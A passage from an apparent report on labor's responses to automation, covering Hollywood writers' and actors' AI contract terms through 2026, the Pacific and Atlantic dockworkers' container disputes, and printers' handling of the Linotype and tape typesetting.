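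The guild did not get its ban on training. Article 72 leaves both sides free to argue in court about whether a studio may train AI on scripts. It also doesn't require a studio to hire a writer. WGA (2023) summarized the deal for members as "AI can't write or rewrite literary material", which is true by definition, but a studio could still film a script that AI wrote alone. Copyright is probably a bigger obstacle to that than the contract. The studios had complained in a May position paper, AMPTP (2023), that AI material can't be copyrighted, and few studios would want to spend $100 million on a film whose script anyone could copy.

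The contract's AI clauses are good at stopping studios from using a cheap draft to cut a writer's fee, which is what the writers said they feared. The media executive Barry Diller's remark to CNBC that they "protected nothing from no one" (quoted in Coyle) therefore seems too harsh. The clauses do much less about a studio that wants fewer writers. The staffing rules in the same contract deal with that, but the guild, which wanted at least seven writers on an eight-episode season, got five.

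### Consent and pay for digital replicas

The actors needed a different kind of rule because a studio can copy a face or a voice without writing anything. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out three categories, and protection weakens from the first to the third.

An *employment-based digital replica* is a copy of a performer's voice or likeness that a producer makes with the performer's physical participation, usually a scan, to show the performer in scenes they never acted. The producer must give 48 hours' notice and get the performer's consent in a clear, separately signed statement. Using the replica in the same film requires a reasonably specific description of the use, unless the scene stays substantially as scripted. The producer estimates how many days the performer would have worked on those scenes and pays for those days. Using the replica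 in another film requires new consent and separate bargaining, although a performer can agree at the outset to named projects. Performers on the large flat fees typical of stars get no extra pay for most of these uses.

A producer can also build a replica from existing material, without employing the performer on the film. The contract calls this an *independently created digital replica*. The producer must get the performer's consent and agree on a price, but the 2023 contract set no minimum. It also made exceptions for uses that the First Amendment protects, such as satire and biography.

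A *synthetic performer* looks like a real person but not like anyone in particular. Nobody exists to give consent, so the producer only had to notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over payment, "if any". This was the weakest of the protections, and arguably the most relevant to whether there will be acting jobs in ten years.

Background actors got similar rules on notice and consent, and a day's pay for being scanned if they were not otherwise working. If the union's account of the July offer is accurate, the terms changed a lot in four months.

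### Video game performers and a deadline that slipped

SAG-AFTRA also represents video game performers, who provide voices, movement and stunts under a separate contract. That contract was due to end in November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. The game performers struck 20 months after ChatGPT's release, later than the writers, even though their contract was due to end first, so expiry alone did not set the date.

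The difference was that the two sides kept extending the old terms while they negotiated. Union members authorized a video game strike in September 2023, while the film actors were still on strike, but the union did not call it until the following July, after more than 18 months of negotiation had stalled over AI (ABC News' *Video game performers reach agreement with 80 video games on AI terms*). An expired contract gives a union the right to strike, but it seems to lead to a quick strike only when the union refuses to work past the expiry date.

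AI was also a much clearer cause here than in film. Voice actors faced software that could imitate them directly, and the talks broke down over AI. So the strike most plainly about AI took about four times as long to begin as the writers' strike, which was mostly about other issues.

The video game strike lasted 320 days (Fuster, 2025, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike*), compared with 148 for the writers' strike and 118 for the film actors'. By early September 2024, 80 games had signed interim agreements with AI protections, so some performers could keep working. This probably eased the pressure on both performers and smaller developers. The final contract raised pay by 15.17% immediately and by 3% in each of three later steps, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI*. It requires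 producers to get consent for digital replicas and disclose their use, and it lets performers suspend their consent to new replica material during a strike.

That last term protects the union's ability to strike. If a company can keep using a voice actor's replica after the actor walks out, the deadline on the next contract puts little pressure on the company.

### The 2026 renewals

Both film contracts came up for renewal in 2026, when AI was far more capable than in 2023, and both unions settled before their contracts expired. If the technology itself had driven the 2023 strikes, 2026 should have brought a worse one.

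The writers' negotiators reached a tentative deal in April after roughly three weeks of talks, which PBS called a surprise. Their main demands had covered AI, pay and health care, and health care took priority. The guild's health fund was in trouble, partly because the industry had shrunk and fewer writers earned enough to pay into it. The new terms should bring the fund at least $321 million over the contract, including $280 million in new money from the companies, according to the WGA's summary. In return, writers will start paying monthly premiums for coverage and will have to earn more to qualify. They also accepted a four-year contract instead of the usual three-year one, and Stage 101 reports that they gave the extra year in exchange for the health money.

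The guild kept all its AI terms from 2023 and added one. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial AI system must now notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss the license, including any payment to writers. This falls short of the ban on training that the guild had wanted three years earlier.

The actors bargained from February 9 to March 15, paused while the studios negotiated with the writers, and finished on May 2. They gained more on AI, as a comparison of the 2023 booklet with the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) shows.

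| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice and a chance to bargain | Only if it brings "significant additional value"; union can seek damages above the human performer's pay |
| Independently created replica | Consent, with no minimum pay | Consent, a day performer's minimum, and residuals |
| Replica used to dub into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films and shows that start shooting from July 2027 |
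| Replica used during a strike | No specific rule | Forbidden where the use needs consent and the performer could refuse to work |
| Licensing performances to train AI | Regular meetings about possible payment | Written notice of a license and discussion on request |

The rule on synthetic performers attracted the most attention. RedShark News reports that union leaders expect it to limit synthetics to a few edge cases. They may be right, but producers agree only that they "do not intend" to use a synthetic without significant additional value, and the summary does not settle whether saving money counts as value. An arbitrator will probably have to decide. The threat of damages is the stronger part of the rule, since in 2023 a producer risked little more than a bargaining session.

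Members approved the deal with 91.42% of the vote on a turnout of 19.25%, as TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports. Turnout on the 2023 contract had been 38.15%.

The writers' contract now runs to May 1, 2030, and the actors' to June 30, 2030. With four-year contracts instead of three-year ones, an announcement made at a random time comes an average of 24 months before expiry, up from 18. If a studio had announced in July 2026 that it would use AI for all its first drafts, the writers could not normally have struck over it for almost four years. Until then, they would have had only their twice-yearly meetings and existing contract clauses. AI could change a lot in that time, so the fourth year may turn out to hurt the writers more than the health money helped them.

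### If the contract had ended in another year

If the writers' contract had expired in May 2022, they would have had the same complaints about streaming but probably no demand about AI. With or without a strike, they would have signed a contract lasting until May 2025, and ChatGPT would have come out seven months into it.

The first response would still have come quickly, since a union can issue statements and lobby in the middle of a contract. The strike and the settlement would have had to wait, and binding AI terms could have come no earlier than about 29 months after ChatGPT's release, instead of ten. The studios could have agreed to talk sooner, but in 2023 they wanted to put off the subject for three years even when facing a strike.

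If Hollywood's first AI negotiation had come in 2025, the likeliest result would have been a later settlement with weaker terms. SAG-AFTRA did negotiate its advertising contracts peacefully that year, winning what it called its strongest AI guardrails to date, and it reported that 96.9% of voters approved. This suggests that unions can win AI terms without striking. But the 2023 strikes had already established consent and payment for replicas in the industry, and a first negotiation in 2025 would have had no such precedent. Writers would also have been bargaining after the studios had had more than two years in which they could have built AI into their routines. Fortune noted in 2023 that ground a union gives up in one contract is hard to win back in the next.

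This is a guess about one industry, and the actors' contract complicates it because it also expired in 2023. If the writers' expiration date alone had moved, the actors would have struck first and won terms that the writers could have copied in 2025.

### Are these unions too strong to be a guide?

Hollywood may be a poor guide to other industries because its unions are unlike almost any others. The WGA represents about 11,500 writers and bargains with all the big studios at once, through an alliance that covers more than 350 producers. A studio cannot easily move its scripts to a non-union competitor. Other unions also backed the writers in 2023. During the 2007–08 strike, the studios made a deal with the directors and used it to pressure the writers. The guild thought the studios were trying this again in 2023 (WGA), but this time the actors went on strike too. Only about 6% of private-sector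 workers in the United States belong to a union.

The objection is right about how much the writers won but weaker on timing. SAG-AFTRA struck over film after 226 days and over games after 604, and the WGA struck in 2023 but settled early in 2026, so the same union can have very different lags. However, SAG-AFTRA has less power in games, where developers can hire non-union voices more easily, and this may explain part of the 604-day lag.

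Strength also affects whether a deadline exists. Most workers whose jobs AI could change have no collective agreement, and so no date on which their employer must bargain with them. A weak union has a date, but it may ask for an AI clause and sign without one. For such a union, the deadline would predict when the demand appears but would be little help in predicting when a settlement on AI follows.

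## How a buyout postpones conflict: container ports

The Hollywood writers struck as soon as their contract ran out. Dockworkers on the US Pacific Coast had contracts end in 1958, 1959 and 1966, after shipping containers appeared, but did not strike until July 1, 1971. In the meantime, their union agreed to a buyout, accepting new machines in return for money and job guarantees for current workers. The first-response lag was about a year, the settlement lag about four and a half years, and the mass-action lag fifteen years.

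On the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, a different union refused to handle some containers and struck within three and a half years. Both unions faced the same machine under the same national labor law, so the two coasts make a better comparison than most pairs of cases.

### What containers replaced

In the early 1950s most cargo still crossed the docks piece by piece, in barrels, bales, sacks and crates. Longshoremen, as Americans call dockworkers, moved it in rope slings and packed it into the ship's hold by hand. According to the Oakland Museum of California's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*, skilled longshoremen took pride in a tight stow, which used every corner of the hold and kept the cargo from shifting at sea.

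Machines had already eliminated some of this work. Unloading a ship of bagged sugar took five gangs seven ten-hour shifts, or 6,650 hours of labor. After conveyor belts began carrying loose sugar in 1942, the same job took 1,000 hours. Containers eliminated more of the work, because a shipper could fill one at a factory and nobody had to handle the contents until it reached the customer. According to the museum, longshore work for one ship fell from 11,088 hours to about 850, a 92% drop.

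Longshoremen also stood to lose their work rules. On the Pacific Coast, no sling load of ordinary cargo could exceed 2,100 pounds. Carlsson's *Mechanization on the Waterfront* describes how eight men were assigned to each hold, though the job often needed four or fewer, so four would drink coffee and play cards while the others worked. Cargo that arrived on a pallet had to come off it, touch the dock, and go onto another pallet before it could be loaded. Employers called these rules wasteful, and some plainly were. But the load limit also protected men's backs, and the union had won it through repeated strikes.

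On April 26, 1956, the *Ideal X*, a converted tanker owned by the former trucker Malcom McLean, left Port Newark, New Jersey, for Houston with 58 containers on its deck. According to Levinson's *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology* (2012), the leaders of both dock unions could see that automation and containers would have dire consequences for their members.

Levinson was writing with hindsight, and people at the time may have been less sure. According to the Journal of Commerce's *Container Revolution*, the newspaper gave the first sailing three paragraphs. It had reported McLean's plans since 1954, so readers of the shipping press could have started worrying then, which would add two years to every lag below. April 1956 is still the better starting date, because few longshoremen are likely to have read about the plans, while a ship full of containers at a New Jersey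 pier was easy to see. The announcement and first use therefore fall on about the same day, whereas for driverless trucks they were years apart.

### The union decides to sell

The International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) represented the Pacific Coast dockworkers, and the Pacific Maritime Association bargained for the shipping lines and port companies. In June 1957, 14 months after the *Ideal X* sailed, an arbitrator settled a pay dispute between them. The arbitrator noted in the award that both sides were concerned about mechanization and drew different conclusions from it, but accepted that they had to work it out together (Pacific Maritime Association, 1957).

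In 1957, a union investigation concluded that the union could probably negotiate "a contract embracing the full use of labor-saving machinery" while protecting its members (Carlsson). The union's leaders informally decided to let employers "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had acquired through their work rules (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). This organized backlash was mild, but it ends the first-response lag because it was a collective demand about the terms of automation.

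The West Coast union was responding to forklifts, pallets and bulk loading as well as containers, and regular container service from the Pacific Coast did not begin until 1958. This makes its first response to containers specifically hard to date.

Despite its reputation for militancy, the union had several reasons to accept the buyout. Trucks and railroads were taking coastal cargo away from ships, and the union's leaders feared that the government would step in if they refused to change (Keesling). They had few allies, because the main federation of industrial unions had expelled the ILWU in 1950 over alleged communist domination. According to Carlsson, the union's president, Harry Bridges, also thought that members could hold off machines on the job for only so long before a showdown.

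The two sides took three years to agree on a price. In 1959 employers put $1.5 million into a fund for one year, and both sides promised to keep the fully registered workforce at its 1958 level, apart from men who left or retired and were not replaced. This contract is arguably the first binding settlement, and counting it as such would shorten the settlement lag to three years and three months. But it left the main questions open, including how to pay out the money.

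Employers had talked since the early 1950s about sharing the gains from machinery, but that required a way to measure them. In May 1960 they offered a wage guarantee in exchange for a free hand, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology* (1977). The two sides then had to agree only on what the employers would get and how much they would pay, without measuring the gains. This was probably wise, because the employers spent 1960 to 1963 building an elaborate system to measure productivity and then abandoned it as statistically unacceptable (Keesling).

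### What $29 million bought

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), signed on October 18, 1960, gave employers most of what they wanted:

- The 2,100-pound limit survived only where men still worked as they had when the union won it.
- Longshoremen no longer had to handle the same cargo twice.
- The minimum number of men in the hold fell from eight to four, rising to six for unloading by hand and eight for loading by hand.
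- If the two sides disagreed about how many men a new method needed, the employer's number applied while the dispute went through the grievance procedure.

In return, employers would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years. With the $1.5 million from 1959, that made $29 million. The deal barred employers from laying off fully registered men because of higher productivity. If machines cut these men's hours below an agreed level, the fund would make up their pay, but not if hours fell because trade was slack. A man with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with $7,920, or stop at 62 and draw the money at $220 a month until his pension began. New York's printers later made a similar deal, accepting new machines in return for job guarantees.

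Two provisions made a fight less likely. If any port stopped work in violation of the deal, employers could withhold up to $13,650 from the fund for each day of the stoppage, their entire daily contribution. Either side could reopen most of the contract every June, but neither could reopen the mechanization terms until July 1966. Members who came to dislike the machines therefore had no scheduled chance to bargain over them for more than five years.

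More than a third of the members who voted opposed the deal, and younger workers were especially critical (Carlsson). Eric Hoffer, a writer who worked on the San Francisco docks, objected that the longshoremen of his day had "no right" to give up or sell what earlier ones had won.

### The men who had no vote

The fund covered "all present fully registered longshoremen and Clerks". It therefore excluded anyone who joined later, as well as two groups already on the docks, the casuals, who were day laborers, and the "B men", who were on probation. B men worked regularly but could choose only from the jobs left over by full members, the "A men". They paid dues but had no vote. In San Francisco, according to Weir's *B Men and Automation* (1967), they could attend union meetings if they sat in a separate part of the balcony.

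Weir's figures make the bargain look worse. Employers paid into the fund out of cargo that all the dockworkers moved, but the older members who could collect from it handled little more than half the tonnage. The accident rate on the Pacific docks rose 20% in the first year. In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men after secret proceedings, and more than 80% of them were black. Weir was one of those expelled, so he was not a neutral observer, but the text of the agreement confirms that the fund was for current members only.

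The union had stopped admitting new registered men in 1948, so by the late 1950s a large share of the voters were nearing retirement, as Boyden points out in *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*. A retirement bonus was worth a lot to them. The people with the most to lose from containers were B men, who had no vote, or boys still at school.

### Why the peace lasted

For the first six years, few men lost any work. The number of hours available on the docks grows roughly at the rate at which cargo grows, minus the rate at which output per hour grows:

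growth in hours ≈ growth in tonnage − growth in tons per hour

Keesling's figures for the Pacific Coast allow a rough calculation. They are imperfect because the mix of cargo changed, but the differences over time are too large to be an artifact of measurement.

| Year | Hours worked (millions) | Tons per hour | Labor cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
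| 1970 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

From 1960 to 1966, tonnage grew by about 8% a year and output per hour by about 6%, so hours worked rose by about 2% a year even though the union had sold its work rules. The Vietnam War supplied some of the extra cargo. So little of the money was used to make up lost pay that the fund still held $13 million in 1966, which the union paid out as bonuses of $1,200 a man (Carlsson).

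Containers arrived in large numbers after 1966. Tonnage grew by about 6% a year until 1970, but output per hour grew by about 14%, so hours fell by 7% a year. Attrition could not keep up. The number of registered men fell by an average of 2% a year, from 16,428 in 1958 to 11,401 in 1975. When work shrinks faster than the workforce, the remaining men get shorter weeks.

The renewal signed in July 1966 made this worse. Employers agreed to pay $34.5 million over five years, and the retirement bonus rose to $13,000 for men of 62 or older with 25 years' service. A man who stayed on after qualifying lost $83.33 a month, up to $3,000. But the new contract cut manning again and dropped the guarantee of weekly pay, which the men had not yet needed but many soon would.

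Weir reports that 42% of A men voted against the renewal. The renewal lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but passed because of San Francisco, where pensioners could vote. The vote was surprisingly close for a deal that included a $13,000 bonus, and the employers should probably have taken it as a warning.

The bonus also weakened support for the deal over time by paying its strongest supporters to leave. Dan Imbagliazzo, a Los Angeles longshoreman, became a B man in June 1966 and a full member in 1968. In *The 71' ILWU Strike Vote!* (2001), he recalls that retired men got the deal's benefits without losing work, while men like him wondered whether they would have a job, let alone a pension.

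### The 1971 strike

By June 1971 the members were ready to strike, and they voted for it 9,317 to 343. The strike began on July 1, the day after the contract expired, and closed all 56 Pacific Coast ports for the first time in 23 years. President Nixon obtained a court order that sent the men back in October. In December they rejected the employers' last offer by 10,072 votes to 746, and in January they walked out again. The strike ended on February 20, 1972, after a total of 134 days without work, according to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972).

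This strike was mostly about automation, unlike the writers' strike in 2023. The Bureau of Labor Statistics identified containers as the central issue in its *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969—July 1975*. Containers had reduced the work and raised the question of who should pack and unpack them. Longshoremen wanted that work done on the docks, but employers had been sending much of it to warehouses where workers often belonged to the Teamsters, the union that lobbied against driverless trucks almost half a century later. The longshoremen also objected to "steady men", skilled crane and machine operators whom companies employed full time instead of hiring them by turns through the union hall.

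The settlement guaranteed A men 36 hours' pay a week and B men 18, capped at a total of $5.2 million a year. It also put a $1-a-ton tax on cargo that anyone outside the union packed into or unpacked from containers within 50 miles of a port. Within four months federal judges had struck down the tax and the union's claim to the work. A federal board that controlled wages during that period of inflation cut the first year's raise from 72 cents an hour to 42, and longshoremen did not get the other 30 cents until 1974.

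Carlsson thinks the men got little more than the employers had offered at the start, and the chronology supports this on the guarantee. Three days before the strike, the employers had offered A men a guarantee of 35 hours a week. The strike won them one more hour. But it also won a guarantee of 18 hours for B men, whom the 1960 deal had left out.

The buyout may not explain all of the delay. The ILWU had last struck the whole coast in 1948, eight years before the *Ideal X*, and its relations with employers had been much calmer since. A union that had avoided coastwide strikes for eight years without a buyout might have done so for several more. The 1971 strike also began the day a contract expired, as in Hollywood, though the 1966 contract had expired without a strike. The main differences by 1971 were that hours had fallen by a quarter, the weekly guarantee had ended, and many of the men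 who had liked the deal had retired.

### Refusal on the East Coast

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) represented dockworkers from Maine to Texas. Late in 1958 its members in New York refused to handle containers that other workers had packed away from the pier, and the union soon extended the ban. The dispute went to an arbitrator. Employers promised that containers would not eliminate jobs during the current contract, and the ILA agreed to handle containers for companies that were using them by November 12, 1958. Other companies would have to notify the union before they started using containers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology North Atlantic Longshoremen 1934-71* (1972).

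On October 1, 1959, about 70,000 men struck along the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, until a court ordered them back to work a week later. They struck because Gulf employers refused to backdate pay, but containers and machinery were also among the unresolved issues. The contract that December left payment for containers to arbitration. In November 1960 the arbitrators ordered New York employers to pay a royalty of 35 cents to $1 per ton of container cargo, depending on how much of the ship was fitted for containers.

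| Event | West Coast | Time since *Ideal X* | East Coast | Time since *Ideal X* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First organized response | June 1957 | 1 year 2 months | November 1958, at the latest | 2 years 7 months |
| First mass action | July 1971 | 15 years 2 months | October 1959 | 3 years 5 months |
| Binding settlement | October 1960 | 4 years 6 months | November 1960 | 4 years 7 months |

The two coasts differ mostly in when they fought. Their settlements came five weeks apart, and the ILA's early strike did not get it a settlement any sooner than the ILWU's quiet bargaining did.

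The ILA kept fighting, and struck for 39 days in 1962 and 1963, mainly over the size of work gangs. In 1965, after another strike, New York employers guaranteed eligible workers 1,600 hours of work or pay a year, and in exchange the union let the standard gang shrink from 20 men to 17 over the next three years. After a two-month strike that ended in February 1969, the guarantee rose to 2,080 hours, or forty hours a week. Baltimore and Philadelphia got 1,800 hours, and other ports made their own terms.

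This was also a buyout, since the men accepted smaller gangs in return for a guaranteed income. But the ILA's deal paid working men, not mainly retiring ones, and its royalty was charged per ton, so the money grew as containers took over. The ILWU had sold its work rules for a fixed sum, agreed before anyone knew how fast containers would spread. By 1971, a guarantee like New York's was one of the Pacific longshoremen's main demands.

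### The British docks

In Britain, a third sequence of events led to a national dock strike. Since 1947 a national scheme had given registered dockers the sole right to dock work in most ports, and from September 1967 employers had to hire them permanently instead of by the day. Container ships had begun crossing the Atlantic to Britain in 1966. Dockers at Tilbury, near London, refused to handle most containers from early 1968 until 1970. Employers then moved container packing to inland depots outside the scheme, where wages were lower.

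Dockers picketed the depots in 1972, and a court jailed five of their leaders that July for defying an order to stop. The five were free within days, but a national dock strike began on July 28 and lasted until mid-August. It ended with better severance pay and a promise of jobs for registered men whose employers no longer needed them. Boyden's figure of 100,000 strikers is much too high, because only about 42,000 dockers were on the register.

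Mass action in Britain began about six years after the first Atlantic container service. The National Dock Labour Scheme protected dockers' jobs but didn't pay them to accept containers, so they had a reason to resist and enough job security to do it. The scheme also gave employers a reason to move the work to places it didn't cover.

### Fair price or stolen jobs?

Admirers of the 1960 deal think the union got a fair price for something it was going to lose anyway. One was James Mitchell, a former Secretary of Labor, who ranked Bridges second only to the miners' leader John L. Lewis in dealing with automation, according to Time's *The Man Who Made The Most of Automation*. *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves in an industry* (2017), published by IBEW Local 1245, a union of utility workers, holds the deal up as a model. Lincoln Fairley, the ILWU's research director at the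 time, admitted that longshoremen suffered a setback but thought it "only temporary" (quoted in Air Freight News).

The evidence for this view is reasonably good. No fully registered man lost his job to higher productivity under the deal. Labor cost per ton was about the same in 1966 as in 1960 even though each man moved 40% more cargo an hour, so pay and benefits rose about as fast as output. The men who stayed did very well later. By 2002 the New York Times was writing about the "$100,000 longshoreman" (Crawford 2022, *Compensation of Longshoremen, Marine Clerks, and Foremen Employed at Marine Terminals*). Employers published the study and have an interest in showing that dockworkers are well paid, but few people would dispute the point.

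Critics argue that the union sold something that did not belong to the men who voted on the deal. Boyden argues that longshoremen should have struck instead, and that employers used the profits from the deal to pay for the containers that destroyed longshoremen's jobs. Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, sees the deal as the source of a conflict between generations that peaked in 1971.

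The price of the buyout looks low. Carlsson estimates that shipping companies saved about $200 million during the first contract, against the $29 million they paid into the fund. Keesling's table gives a smaller figure of about $130 million by the middle of 1966, which values the hours saved each year at that year's labor cost and excludes the benefit of getting ships out of port sooner. On these figures, the fund gave workers between a seventh and a quarter of the savings, and wage increases gave them some more.

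The second contract was much worse for the dockworkers than the first. Between 1966 and 1970, output per hour rose by 71% while the employers' labor cost per hour rose by only 18%, so labor cost per ton fell by almost a third. Most of the gain from containers went to employers, and the dockworkers had no wage guarantee during those years.

Refusing the 1960 buyout probably would not have saved the jobs. The ILA struck repeatedly, and Levinson reports that in 2005 a tax on containers was still paying New York longshoremen whose work containers had supposedly eliminated. A strike in 1960 could perhaps have won a royalty or a better guarantee, but it could not have persuaded shippers to go back to paying for 11,088 hours of labor on a ship that needed 850. Carlsson blames the deal for killing the port of San Francisco, but the port lacked the space and rail lines that containers needed, which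 Oakland had.

So the critics are probably wrong that the union sold the next generation's jobs, but right that it kept the proceeds from that generation. The 1960 agreement would have been fairer if B men and later members had shared in the fund, and if payments had risen with the number of containers. Both changes were possible, since the East Coast had a container royalty within weeks and the 1972 settlement covered B men. They might also have delayed the strike longer.

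### Automated terminals

The 1960 deal covered the loading of ships but not related jobs. Computers took over checking cargo and planning loads, and warehouses and repair shops moved inland. Levinson traces a 2012 strike by a few hundred port clerks in Southern California to this omission. Thousands of longshoremen refused to cross the clerks' picket lines, partly because they expected their own jobs to be next.

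In an automated terminal, unmanned cranes stack the containers and driverless vehicles carry them across the yard. The first opened in Rotterdam in 1993. The ILWU accepted such terminals in its 2008 contract, and several in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since automated. The ILA won a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment in its 2018 contract, before any East Coast port had built one.

That contract expired on September 30, 2024. In June the union had broken off national talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, was letting trucks through its gate automatically, without ILA members. About 45,000 dockworkers struck on October 1, partly over automation, in the first strike along the whole East and Gulf coasts since 1977. They went back three days later with an agreement on pay but no promise about cranes, and left automation for talks that had to finish by January 15,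 2025.

Employers may have regretted agreeing to the raise in October, because it left them with less to offer in January in exchange for more freedom to automate. President-elect Donald Trump had also publicly sided with the union in December. The January 8 deal kept the ban on full automation and let employers bring in more semi-automated cranes only if they also added ILA jobs. Members ratified it in February with nearly 99% in favor. Fortune (2025) reported that top-scale pay would rise 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour.

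This is close to the reverse of the 1960 bargain, in which employers paid for the right to use any machine they liked, with fewer men. The ILA now has both the money and a limit on the machines, though the next contract could weaken or remove that limit. Dockworkers hired in 2025 got the same protection as everyone else, so there is no obvious equivalent of the B men to lead the next revolt.

The ILA's contract runs until September 30, 2030, and the ILWU's until July 1, 2028. If a terminal operator announced a driverless yard in December 2026, the ILA could take it to arbitration as a breach of contract, and the ILWU could argue about staffing and who maintains the machines. Neither union could normally strike over it until its contract expired, at least a year and a half later.

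## How control of the new machine slows the fight: typesetting

The Pacific Coast dockworkers let employers run the new machines as they liked, for a price, but American printers, whose most skilled members set type, insisted on running the new machines themselves. They hardly fought the Linotype, which arrived in 1886, and they gained a shorter working day. When punched tape and computers followed after the Second World War, New York's newspaper printers did not hold a large strike for 14 years, and the final settlement took 26. Printers in London had far less time to respond in 1986, because their employer had equipped a new plant in secret.

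### From single letters to whole lines

A hand compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, lined them up in a small tray called a composing stick, and locked the finished lines into a frame for the press. Afterwards every letter had to go back into the case. According to The Skyscraper Museum's *Linotype Machine*, the method had changed little since the fifteenth century.

The New York Tribune began using the Linotype in 1886. As the operator typed on its keyboard, the machine lined up a mold for each letter and then cast the whole line as one bar of lead, which went back into the melting pot after printing. Barnett (1926), in *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, put the average speed of hand setting at no more than 1,000 ems an hour (an em is a square as wide as the type is high). A Linotype operator set 4,000 to 6,000 ems an hour.

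Manufacturers built fewer than 70 Linotypes a year until 1892 but 1,076 in 1895, and by January 1904 about 7,500 were running in the United States and Canada. Barnett worked out how many hand compositors could have lost their places. Each machine did the work of four people, many ran for more than one shift, and operators worked eight hours where hand compositors had worked ten:

7,500 machines × 4 compositors × 1.5 operators per machine × 0.8 for shorter hours = 36,000

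The actual job loss was much smaller. In 1895 the New York local reported on 15 offices that had installed 293 machines. The number of regular printers there had fallen from 1,512 to 968, a drop of 36%, or fewer than two printers per machine. These figures leave out 396 substitutes who had also worked there, so the real loss may have been larger. But most of the new operators were former hand compositors, and publishers used the cheaper type to print more.

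### Claiming the Linotype

The International Typographical Union (ITU) first responded in June 1888, after a lag of about two years, when fewer than 100 machines were running. Its convention recommended that local unions recognize typesetting machines and try to have union men run them at the same pay as hand compositors. In 1889 the union turned this recommendation into a rule that only "practical printers" could operate the machines in any office it controlled.

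Members were slow to take up the offer, and in 1890 the convention had to urge them to learn the machine. The next year the Indianapolis local sent two members to New York to watch Linotypes at work. They predicted speeds of 4,000 ems an hour and advised the union to ask for hourly or weekly pay and a shorter day. The 1891 convention adopted both ideas and limited the day to eight hours. The union repealed these national rules two years later to satisfy locals that disliked national control, but most local contracts for operators still followed them.

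The union also made sure it could supply operators. Locals accepted lower pay, on "learners' scales," for members in training, and some bought or rented Linotypes for members to practice on. Apprentices learned faster, but they had to stay off the machines until the last weeks of their training so that the jobs would go to displaced compositors. When some members wanted to compete with the machines by cutting the price of hand setting, the union's president, Prescott, told them they would have to accept cuts of 40% to 60% and could live better in almost any unskilled job.

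Barnett found "practically none" of what he called direct opposition. Local unions could not legally strike without the national board's permission, and when a few refused to set a scale for the machines, the board pressed them to change their minds. The Linotype case therefore has a first-response lag and a settlement lag of perhaps five years, but no mass-action lag to measure.

Despite this peace, many printers could not find work between 1894 and 1896, during a depression. The unemployed were mostly older men who had spent their lives setting plain text and could not reach a useful speed on a keyboard. Some moved to small towns that the machine had not reached, and others left printing. After 1897, demand for printed matter grew enough to more than replace the lost work. By 1904, at least four-fifths of union operators worked 48 hours a week or less. They earned about 20% more per hour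 than hand compositors had in 1891, so eight hours paid roughly what ten used to.

### Union power or printers' skill

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, credited this outcome to the union's strength. An organizer for the federation testified that without the union, typists would have been running the machines. Barnett granted that the union had some leverage, particularly over big-city newspapers, which feared boycotts. But employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up. Non-union shops, which could hire anyone, also put printers on their Linotypes, as did shops in other countries. The operator still had to know spelling, spacing and layout, and to think faster than before. So the union was demanding what most employers would have chosen anyway.

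Stonecutters made a similar demand over mechanical planers, which cut and smoothed building stone and could be run without them. Chicago contractors began using planers in about 1892 and hired laborers to run them. The local union demanded in 1895 that union men run the planers, and struck in January 1896. It first got the laborers replaced with stonecutters, then won a minimum number of hand cutters for each planer, and in June 1899 won a complete shutdown of the planers. The shutdown ended after a citywide building dispute in 1900. Barnett estimated that by 1915 labor-saving devices had displaced about half the country's stonecutters.

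Competition from concrete and terra cotta also hurt the stonecutters, while the printers had a growing market. Still, the contrast suggests that workers' claim to a machine lasts much longer when they are needed to run it.

### Tape and film in New York

The next inventions needed New York printers much less. With the Teletypesetter, a typist punched holes in a paper tape, which then drove a Linotype with nobody at its keyboard. Kerth (2024), in *Recalling the ITU*, describes learning it at the Oakland Tribune in 1962, when she was young and "rather aimless". A newspaper could also buy tape from a wire service and set whole stories that none of its own printers had typed. Photocomposition, or "cold type", replaced lead with images of letters on film or paper, and computers later took over spacing and line breaks.

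New York's newspaper printers belonged to ITU Local 6, known as Big Six. *Adapt or Resist?* (Parker, 2022) traces the local's resistance from 1948. Its account of the years to 1963 relies largely on a history by Harry Kelber and Carl Schlesinger, who had good access as members of the local but were hardly neutral.

In 1948 Big Six demanded control of the new processes, but that August it settled for a clause that let publishers use substitutes for ordinary typesetting only during a strike. This gave both sides a reason to avoid conflict, since publishers could not automate while the printers worked, and printers knew that a strike would let publishers use the machines. The clause survived two renewals, and until 1955 no New York daily had a Teletypesetter unit in its composing room, although about 3,000 were running elsewhere in the country.

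In March 1955 the publishers agreed that the new equipment belonged to Big Six. The union could then set rules for it that used up most of the savings:

- At the Wall Street Journal, union members had to punch all the tape for its in-house operation, and one had to attend each tape-driven machine.
- From 1961, any paper adopting tape had to train twice as many operators as it needed, for 70 weeks at full pay, at a cost of $2,000 each.
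- One printer could watch at most three machines, and tape from outside required a separate agreement.

By 1962 only papers that also printed editions in other cities had found tape worth the trouble.

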